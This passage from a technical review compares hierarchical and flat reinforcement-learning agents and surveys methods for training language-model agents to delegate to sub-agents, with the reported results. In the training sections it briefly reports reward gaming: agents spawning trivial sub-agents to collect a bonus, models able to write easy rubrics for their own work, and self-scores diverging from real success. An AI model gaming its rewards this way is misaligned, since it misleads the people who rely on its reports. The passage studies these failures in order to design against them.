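| Matthews and colleagues | The agents' own exploration | Five reward functions chosen by the researchers | Exploration |

An agent that collects its own data must find a successful strategy before it can learn from that strategy's results. If hierarchy helps the agent find one, this benefit can be large enough to hide hierarchy's other effects. Training on fixed recordings removes the benefit and leaves only differences in learning. The robotics results therefore do not contradict the finding that exploration explained most of HIRO's success. A shadow agent falls between the two setups because it receives good experience from another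 agent while also collecting its own.

The gains from hierarchy also depend on the flat agent's learning targets. HIRO lost its training advantage when the flat agent used 3-step returns. In the small grids, flat agents that passed rewards back without decay came close to the hierarchical ones, and in robotics, n-step returns alone produced much of the improvement. PPO already learns from many steps at a time, which may have left the controller in NetHack with less to improve. Much of hierarchy's apparent advantage in learning values may therefore come from longer learning targets, as long as the returns are not too noisy.

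Some hierarchies also contain useful knowledge from their designers. In the ant tasks, the designers chose positions as goals, which gave the agent information about what kind of progress mattered. In NetHack, a reward for going up pointed the agent toward a strategy that the basic flat agent had missed. Option-critic received no such help and its gains were smaller, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. A fair test has to give the flat agent the same information in a form it can use, as Explore & Exploit did with positions.

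*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a controller that acts by changing the internal activity of a trained sequence model instead of choosing elementary actions. It had the highest success rate at the start of training, so it explored better than the other methods. But some of the other methods also started with high success rates and still failed to learn from their successes, so better exploration is not always enough. In these tasks, acting over longer periods seems to have helped the agent learn from its successes as well as find them.

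A similar test in NetHack would be to train a flat agent partly on games played by HBS. If the flat agent then matched HBS, exploration would be the likely explanation for HBS's advantage; otherwise, the hierarchy probably also makes learning easier. Matthews and colleagues did not run this experiment, so their explanation rests on the discount sweep, the places the agents visited and the effect of adding reward functions.

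## Language-model agents trained to call sub-agents

A language model can serve as both controller and worker. It writes a subtask in ordinary language, and a separate run of the same model, called a sub-agent, carries it out and returns a result. The designer doesn't need a second network or a fixed list of options. Since 2025, several groups have used reinforcement learning to teach models when to call sub-agents and how to carry out the subtasks.

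### Handing a subtask to a fresh run

A model's context is the text it can read when it chooses the next token. A flat agent keeps its whole history in context, so the context grows with every turn. If it has to check ten documents of 20,000 tokens each, the documents add 200,000 tokens. With sub-agents, the main run starts a fresh run for each document. Each sub-agent reads 20,000 tokens and returns a message of perhaps 300, so the main run's context grows by only 3,000 tokens plus the instructions it wrote. The sub-agents together still read all 200,000 tokens.

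An agent that calls a sub-agent waits for a result and then continues, much as a parent task does in MAXQ. But a MAXQ parent sees the state of the environment when its subroutine ends, while the calling agent may see only the sub-agent's message.

Calls to sub-agents shorten the main run's task, as options do, because the main run makes a few decisions about documents instead of hundreds about pages and searches. But they also make credit harder to assign. If the final answer is wrong, the main run may have asked the wrong question, a sub-agent may have misread a document, or the main run may have misused a correct report. In each case, plain GRPO gives every token in all of these runs the same negative credit.

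### What recursion adds in theory

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, studied a model with two special actions, "call" and "return". A called run can make calls of its own, so the unfinished contexts form a stack, and the model reads only the one on top. They proved that an active context of size proportional to S is enough for the model to solve any problem an ordinary program can solve in a number of steps exponential in S.

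The model does this by recomputing information instead of storing it. In one construction, each context contains the input, a step number and a position in the program's memory, and the run must compute what that position holds after that step. It does this by calling other runs that do the same for earlier steps. These numbers take up very little space, since a million steps need 20 binary digits and doubling the number of steps adds one more.

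| Way of managing the context | What a context of size S is enough for |
|---|---|
| One growing context | Computations of about S steps, and none much longer than S² |
| Summarising and discarding old text | Any computation that needs memory of size S |
| Calls with a fixed number of levels | The same as summarising |
| Calls with unlimited levels | Any computation of up to exponentially many steps in S |

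A model that keeps summarising its own work can also run for exponentially many steps, but everything it needs to remember must fit within the context length S at each step. Yang and colleagues proved that no other way of managing a single context can do better. For contexts that grow polynomially with the input, the advantage of deep recursion is the gap between the complexity classes PSPACE and EXPTIME, which researchers widely believe to be different.

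The theorem requires deep recursion, and a computation of a million steps may need a stack with millions of unfinished runs. A system with only one level of sub-agents, like several of those below, has no such theoretical advantage over summarising. Run time can also grow rapidly. If every answer depends on two answers from the step before, going back 30 steps takes about a billion calls unless the model keeps a record of earlier answers, which the basic version does not.

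The theorem also assumes that the input fits into the active context. Recursion does not help find one fact in a document that is too long to fit. The theorem concerns what a suitable network could compute and does not show that training would produce that network.

### Separate contexts without a credit problem

Supervised training isolates the effect of a separate context. The model learns from complete, correct solutions, so training doesn't require identifying which step led to a reward.

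Yang and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether a player can force a win on a 4 × 4 Go board. An exact solver supplied the search for each position. They presented the same searches in three formats, using the same network and number of updates for each. The table shows how often the network reproduced the whole search correctly.

| Format | Positions like those in training | Longer searches than in training | Largest active context |
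|---|---|---|---|
| One growing context | 73.4% | 1.0% | 16,356 tokens |
| One context with erasures and summaries | 71.0% | 5.6% | 595 tokens |
| Recursive calls | 91.8% | 38.5% | 54 tokens |

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on arithmetic expressions. One read the whole record of a calculation, and the other read only the current subproblem. Both were nearly perfect on records no longer than those in training. On records 1.25 to 1.5 times the training limit, the model that read only the current subproblem answered 99.3% correctly, while the model that read the whole record answered 24.5% correctly. This is because a model that sees everything can learn shortcuts, such as copying a visible number that happened to equal the answer in training. Hiding irrelevant text rules out these shortcuts. Part of the benefit of sub-agents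 on long tasks may therefore be unrelated to credit assignment.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, handle long inputs by storing the user's text as a variable in a programming environment instead of placing it in the model's context. The model writes code that cuts the text into pieces and calls a model on each piece, so a short loop can start thousands of calls. The main experiments used existing models without further training.

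The table shows scores out of 100 for two models from 2025. Each BrowseComp-Plus question came with 1,000 documents, totaling 6 to 11 million tokens. OOLONG-Pairs requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a text, and CodeQA consists of questions about collections of program files.

| Set-up | GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA |
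|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 20.0 |
| Text as a variable, no calls | 88.0 | 43.9 | 46.0 | 66.0 |
| One level of calls | 91.3 | 58.0 | 44.7 | 56.0 |
| Two levels | 92.0 | 65.5 | 68.0 | 54.0 |
| Three levels | 92.0 | 76.0 | 68.7 | 44.0 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, almost all of GPT-5's gain came from keeping the text outside the context. Sub-calls mattered much more on OOLONG-Pairs, where the model has to process nearly every entry. Additional levels of sub-calls made Qwen3-Coder worse on CodeQA. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to the model's frequent programming mistakes, which spread when they also occur in sub-calls.

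Models also do not always divide tasks well. On a set of long reasoning problems, one level of calls raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. Hints about how to split the problems raised the overall score to 65.6% and the mathematics score to 32.0%. Training could in principle teach the model to split problems this way without hints.

### Branching and returning

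*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 36-billion-parameter model trained to use two actions. "Branch" opens a temporary working context for a subtask, with instructions the model writes itself. "Return" closes the branch, removes its intermediate steps from the context and leaves a short message about the outcome. A branch starts with the text of the main thread so far and cannot open branches of its own. The active context holds up to 32,768 tokens, and with ten branches the agent can process about 327,000 in total.

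Rewarding only the final outcome led the model to fill the main thread with long searches, or to finish a subtask and then continue with the rest of the task inside the same branch. The training method, FoldGRPO, therefore adds three penalties to GRPO.

| Behaviour | Penalty Q | Tokens that receive it |
|---|---|---|
| The main thread fills more than half of the context limit | −1 | The main thread, except turns that open a branch |
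| A branch does work outside its subtask | −0.2 | The whole branch |
| A tool call fails | −1 | That turn |

A smaller language model, GPT-5-nano, judges whether a branch kept to its subtask by comparing the branch's instructions with the message it returned. For each token, FoldGRPO adds Q to the attempt's outcome R, which is 0 or 1, and clips the sum to the range 0 to 1. It then calculates the token's credit as GRPO does, by subtracting the mean outcome and dividing by the standard deviation of the outcomes, both computed without Q.

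In the earlier GRPO example, where two of eight attempts succeed, tokens without a penalty still get +1.73 or −0.58. In a successful attempt, a branch that strays from its subtask gets +1.27, and an overfull main thread gets −0.58, the same as if the attempt had failed. In a failed attempt, the penalties have no effect because R + Q cannot fall below 0, so every token gets −0.58, even in a branch that completes its subtask perfectly. FoldGRPO therefore mainly trains the model to prefer some ways of succeeding over others.

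The table compares agents based on the same model after training. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, which tests check automatically.

| Agent and training method | Active context | BrowseComp-Plus | Tool calls per question | SWE-bench Verified | Tool calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, GRPO | 32,768 | 44.6% | 5.5 | 48.0% | 27.8 |
| Flat, GRPO | 327,680 | 54.0% | 10.2 | 57.4% | 55.4 |
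| Summarising, GRPO | 32,768 | 52.7% | 18.0 | 55.0% | 74.9 |
| Folding, GRPO | 32,768 | 56.7% | 16.0 | 56.4% | 79.5 |
| Folding, FoldGRPO | 32,768 | 62.0% | 19.2 | 58.0% | 96.5 |

The folding agent did at least as well as a flat agent with ten times the active context, but the evidence that it did better is weaker. BrowseComp-Plus had 150 test questions, so the folding agent's 62.0% and the flat agent's 54.0% correspond to 93 and 81 correct answers. That difference is about 1.4 standard errors if the two results are independent. On SWE-bench Verified, the difference is three problems out of 500.

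The penalties changed the agent's behaviour more than its success rate. With FoldGRPO, the agent finished within its limits on 96.2% of software problems, up from 61.2% with GRPO, but the share it solved rose by only 1.6 percentage points. On BrowseComp-Plus, the average main thread shrank from about 22,000 tokens to about 8,000, and accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, or eight questions.

### Rewarding every run separately

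In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) let sub-agents start further sub-agents and trained all of the runs together. The agent works by writing Python code and starts a sub-agent by calling a function. The code can store the result, combine it with other results or pass it on, and the agent can run several sub-agents at the same time.

Each run receives its own reward:

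reward = s + λ × (average success of its direct sub-agents)

Here, s is the run's success at its own task, from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of a bonus for delegating well. A run without sub-agents gets no bonus.

Suppose λ is 0.4 and the main run starts four sub-agents. Three of them succeed, but the main run gives the wrong final answer, so its reward is 0 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. To turn rewards into credit, the method subtracts the average reward of the main runs in other attempts at the same task. The table assumes that this average is 0.5.

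| Run | Reward | Credit with separate rewards | Credit if every run gets the main run's outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Each successful sub-agent | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Failed sub-agent | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The sub-agents that did their work now get positive credit, even though the attempt failed. The comparison is imprecise because the average comes from the whole task, and a sub-agent with an easy subtask will usually beat that average. Gandhi and colleagues prove that this does not bias the update, but it can add noise.

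A tree of runs can also contain far more runs at deep levels than at the top. To keep those levels from dominating training, the method multiplies the credit of each run at depth d by

N/((D+1)N_d)

where N is the total number of runs, D+1 is the number of levels and N_d is the number of runs at depth d. Suppose a batch contains 8 main runs, 32 sub-agents and 160 sub-agents that those 32 started. Without weighting, the deepest level makes up 80% of the batch. The weights are about 8.3, 2.1 and 0.42, so each level receives a third of the total weight.

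An experiment on TextCraft-Synth, in which the agent makes items from recipes that depend on other recipes, tested the two ideas separately. The table shows success rates after 100 updates. All four versions could call sub-agents, so the differences come from how each version assigned and weighted credit.

| | Every run counts equally | Every level counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Every run gets the main run's outcome | 61% | 79% |
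| Every run gets its own reward | 75% | 89% |

Separate rewards added 10 to 14 points, and weighting by depth added 14 to 18. These gains are direct evidence that credit assignment matters in such systems, although TextCraft-Synth suits separate rewards unusually well because a program can check every subtask.

In their main experiments, Gandhi and colleagues trained both recursive and flat agents and compared them. Oolong-Real questions are about transcripts of at least 55,000 tokens, and DeepDive questions require chains of web searches. The last two columns cover only tasks on which both agents succeeded or, for Oolong-Real, both scored above zero.

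| Benchmark | Flat agent | Recursive agent | Steps, flat and recursive | Seconds, flat and recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth, context of 8,000 tokens | 24% | 95% | 16 and 33 | 7 and 10 |
| TextCraft-Synth, context of up to 256,000 | 73% | 96% | 54 and 115 | 36 and 20 |
| Oolong-Real, average score out of 1 | 0.203 | 0.320 | 7 and 62 | 13 and 175 |
| DeepDive | 24% | 40% | 5 and 121 | 13 and 233 |

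With the larger context, the hardest crafting tasks fit into a single run, but the flat agent still solved only 20% of them, while the recursive agent solved 88%. Both had trained only on tasks of medium difficulty. The recursive agent had at most six levels of calls during training but used more on some hard problems. The DeepDive result is less certain because the test had only 50 questions and the difference was eight correct answers.

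Whether delegation saved time depended on the task. On TextCraft-Synth, 83.9% of calls ran in parallel with others, but on DeepDive, where each search depended on earlier results, only 1.6% did.

Only the Oolong-Real experiment used the delegation bonus, which was meant to get the agent to start delegating. When the researchers rewarded the number of successful sub-agents instead of the sub-agents' success rate, the agent launched many of them on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its own success rate collapsed after about 40 updates. Rewarding the sub-agents' success rate is safer, but it does not measure whether the subtasks are useful, so a single trivial subtask that succeeds earns the full bonus of 0.4 under the formula.

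### Training only the orchestrator

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report for a model from the Chinese AI company Moonshot, describes another way to handle ambiguous credit. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to update only the orchestrator, the main run that divides the task and starts sub-agents. It froze the sub-agents during training and left their actions out of the training objective. The report also cites unstable training as a reason for this. Kimi's announcement describes swarms of up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps.

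Freezing the sub-agents makes them part of the orchestrator's environment, as fixed options are for a controller. Their policies then stay the same while the orchestrator trains, and no sub-agent is penalized for another agent's mistake. But the sub-agents also cannot adapt to the orchestrator. In the ant experiments with HIRO, freezing the lower level worsened performance on the harder tasks, where the robot needed new movements. A language model starts with much broader skills, so the loss may be smaller, but the two cases are too different for a firm prediction.

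Freezing the sub-agents also solves only part of the credit problem. If a sensible plan fails because a sub-agent made a mistake, training still penalizes the orchestrator. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, adds that the decision to start a sub-agent is hard to evaluate from outcomes, because one attempt shows what happened with that sub-agent but not what would have happened without it. Zhang also surveyed methods for training each decision an orchestrator makes, and as of May 2026 found none that explicitly trained it to decide when to stop.

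### Who judges the subtasks

Separate rewards require judging each subtask. A program can check whether a crafting agent made the right item, but a subtask such as "find out who advised the last sultan" has no such automatic check. On Oolong-Real and DeepDive, Gandhi and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5-mini, to judge the sub-agents. This is costly when each attempt contains dozens of runs, and the judge can be wrong. Even a correct judgement shows only whether a sub-agent did what its caller asked, not whether the request was useful.

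In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a method called SERA to train the model to do most of the judging itself. Before a sub-agent starts, its caller writes a rubric, a short list of weighted criteria for success. The rubric is then fixed, so the caller cannot adjust it to fit the result. After the sub-agent finishes, another run of the same model scores its work on each criterion. For example, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and scores of 1 and 0.5, the reward is 0.8. A sub-agent that did not complete its subtask gets 0.

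The model could learn to write rubrics that are easy to satisfy. To prevent this, SERA occasionally repeats a subtask several times from the same starting point and has a program or an external judge mark each result as a success or a failure. Training then rewards the model for writing rubrics that score the successes above the failures. The external marks are used only to train rubric writing, and the sub-agents' ordinary rewards come from the rubric scores.

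SERA also gives credit for dividing the task well. It counts the "leaves", which are runs that start no sub-agents. If the whole task succeeds, each decision to delegate earns the fraction of all leaves that it led to, so a decision that led to four of ten leaves earns 0.4. If the task fails, these decisions earn nothing. This credit measures how much work passed through a delegation, which is only loosely related to whether the division was sensible. Under this formula, an agent that hands its entire task to a single sub-agent earns the maximum of 1.

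The experiments used a 4-billion-parameter model. The table shows average success rates over three training runs. TextWorld-Sync is a set of text-based tasks that require coordination, and it has no automatic check for subtasks. The crafting tasks include an extra-hard level, so the percentages are not comparable with those of Gandhi and colleagues above.

| Method | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
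|---|---|---|
| Flat agent, GRPO | 29.0% | 39.3% |
| Recursive Agent Optimization | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| Rubric scores as rewards, without training the rubrics | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| The same, with trained rubrics | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| Full SERA, with credit for dividing the task | 74.3% | 65.1% |

Untrained rubrics helped little, and they did not help at all on TextWorld-Sync, where training them against verified results added 9 points. Lyu and colleagues argue that learning to judge subtasks also makes the model better at solving them, because the same network does both. But when they added rubric training to Recursive Agent Optimization and kept its success-or-failure rewards, the result on TextWorld-Sync fell to 45.6%. The benefit therefore depended on using the rubric scores as rewards.

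SERA made about 36,000 calls to the external judge on TextWorld-Sync, compared with 148,000 for Recursive Agent Optimization. It still needed some outside check. Success on TextCraft-Synth fell from 74.8% to 65.8% when the researchers also rewarded rubrics for spreading their scores widely, whether or not the higher scores went to better work. Lyu and colleagues tested only one small model on two synthetic benchmarks and acknowledge that a model's scores for its own work could diverge from real success.

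### What a returned message leaves out

Suppose a sub-agent reads a contract and reports the price but not the cancellation date. If a later decision depends on the date, the caller cannot tell from the report that it is missing. Two situations that call for different choices then look identical, as they did in the training segments that left out the decisive first action. The caller can ask again, but only if it suspects that something is missing. After a failure, it is also unclear whether the sub-agent should have included the date or the caller should have asked for it.

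*FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem in search agents that summarise their own history. Summaries may make up only 10% of the tokens a model writes, which gives them about a tenth of the influence on each update, although every later decision depends on them. Training also changes the summaries and therefore the text the model sees afterwards. A bad summary leads to worse actions and lower rewards, which can produce still worse summaries until training collapses. This is a version of the problem that arises when options change while the controller is learning to use them.

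The method gives summaries a separate update and their own reward. A summary receives a reward of 0.2 if the model used it and the task succeeded, and −0.2 if the model wrote it before having anything to summarise. This is still outcome credit, because every summary used in a successful attempt receives the same bonus, whether or not it contained the crucial detail.

The method also penalises differences between the choices the model makes from the summary and those it makes from the full record. Adding this penalty raised the score on one of two question sets from 34.9 to 38.5 and lowered it on the other from 33.3 to 32.9. The comparison requires the full record to fit into the context, so it cannot be used for the longest tasks, where the model needs summaries most.

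### Credit, context or extra computation

The model card *Kimi K2.5* reports that on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, the model scored 60.6% as a single agent, 74.9% as a single agent that managed its context, and 78.4% with a swarm of sub-agents. Managing context without sub-agents was therefore enough to gain about 14 of the swarm's 18 points. On WideSearch, which involves collecting many separate items, the swarm raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0%.

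Extra computation is harder to rule out as an explanation. On DeepDive questions that both agents answered correctly, the recursive agent took 23 times as many steps as the flat one. It may have answered more questions partly because it searched more. A flat agent that made several attempts and chose the best answer might also improve.

But more searching does not always help. When Sun and colleagues trained both agents with ordinary GRPO, the folding agent scored higher on BrowseComp-Plus than the summarising agent, with slightly fewer tool calls. They also trained a version of the folding agent that could run several branches at once. It read 110 web pages per question instead of 80 but scored 61.3%, about the same as the version without parallel branches.

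Running more sub-agents at once does not necessarily save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared models as orchestrators. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents simultaneously, but its speed-up was no greater than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The speed-up depends on whether the orchestrator avoids repeated work and unnecessary waiting.

These comparisons do not show how much delegation adds over a flat agent that has the same number of steps, a way to clear its context and a separate reward for each subtask it finishes. Sun and colleagues' summarising agent had a similar token budget and could clear its context, but it learned only from the final outcome. Gandhi and colleagues tested separate rewards, but they compared recursive agents only with one another.
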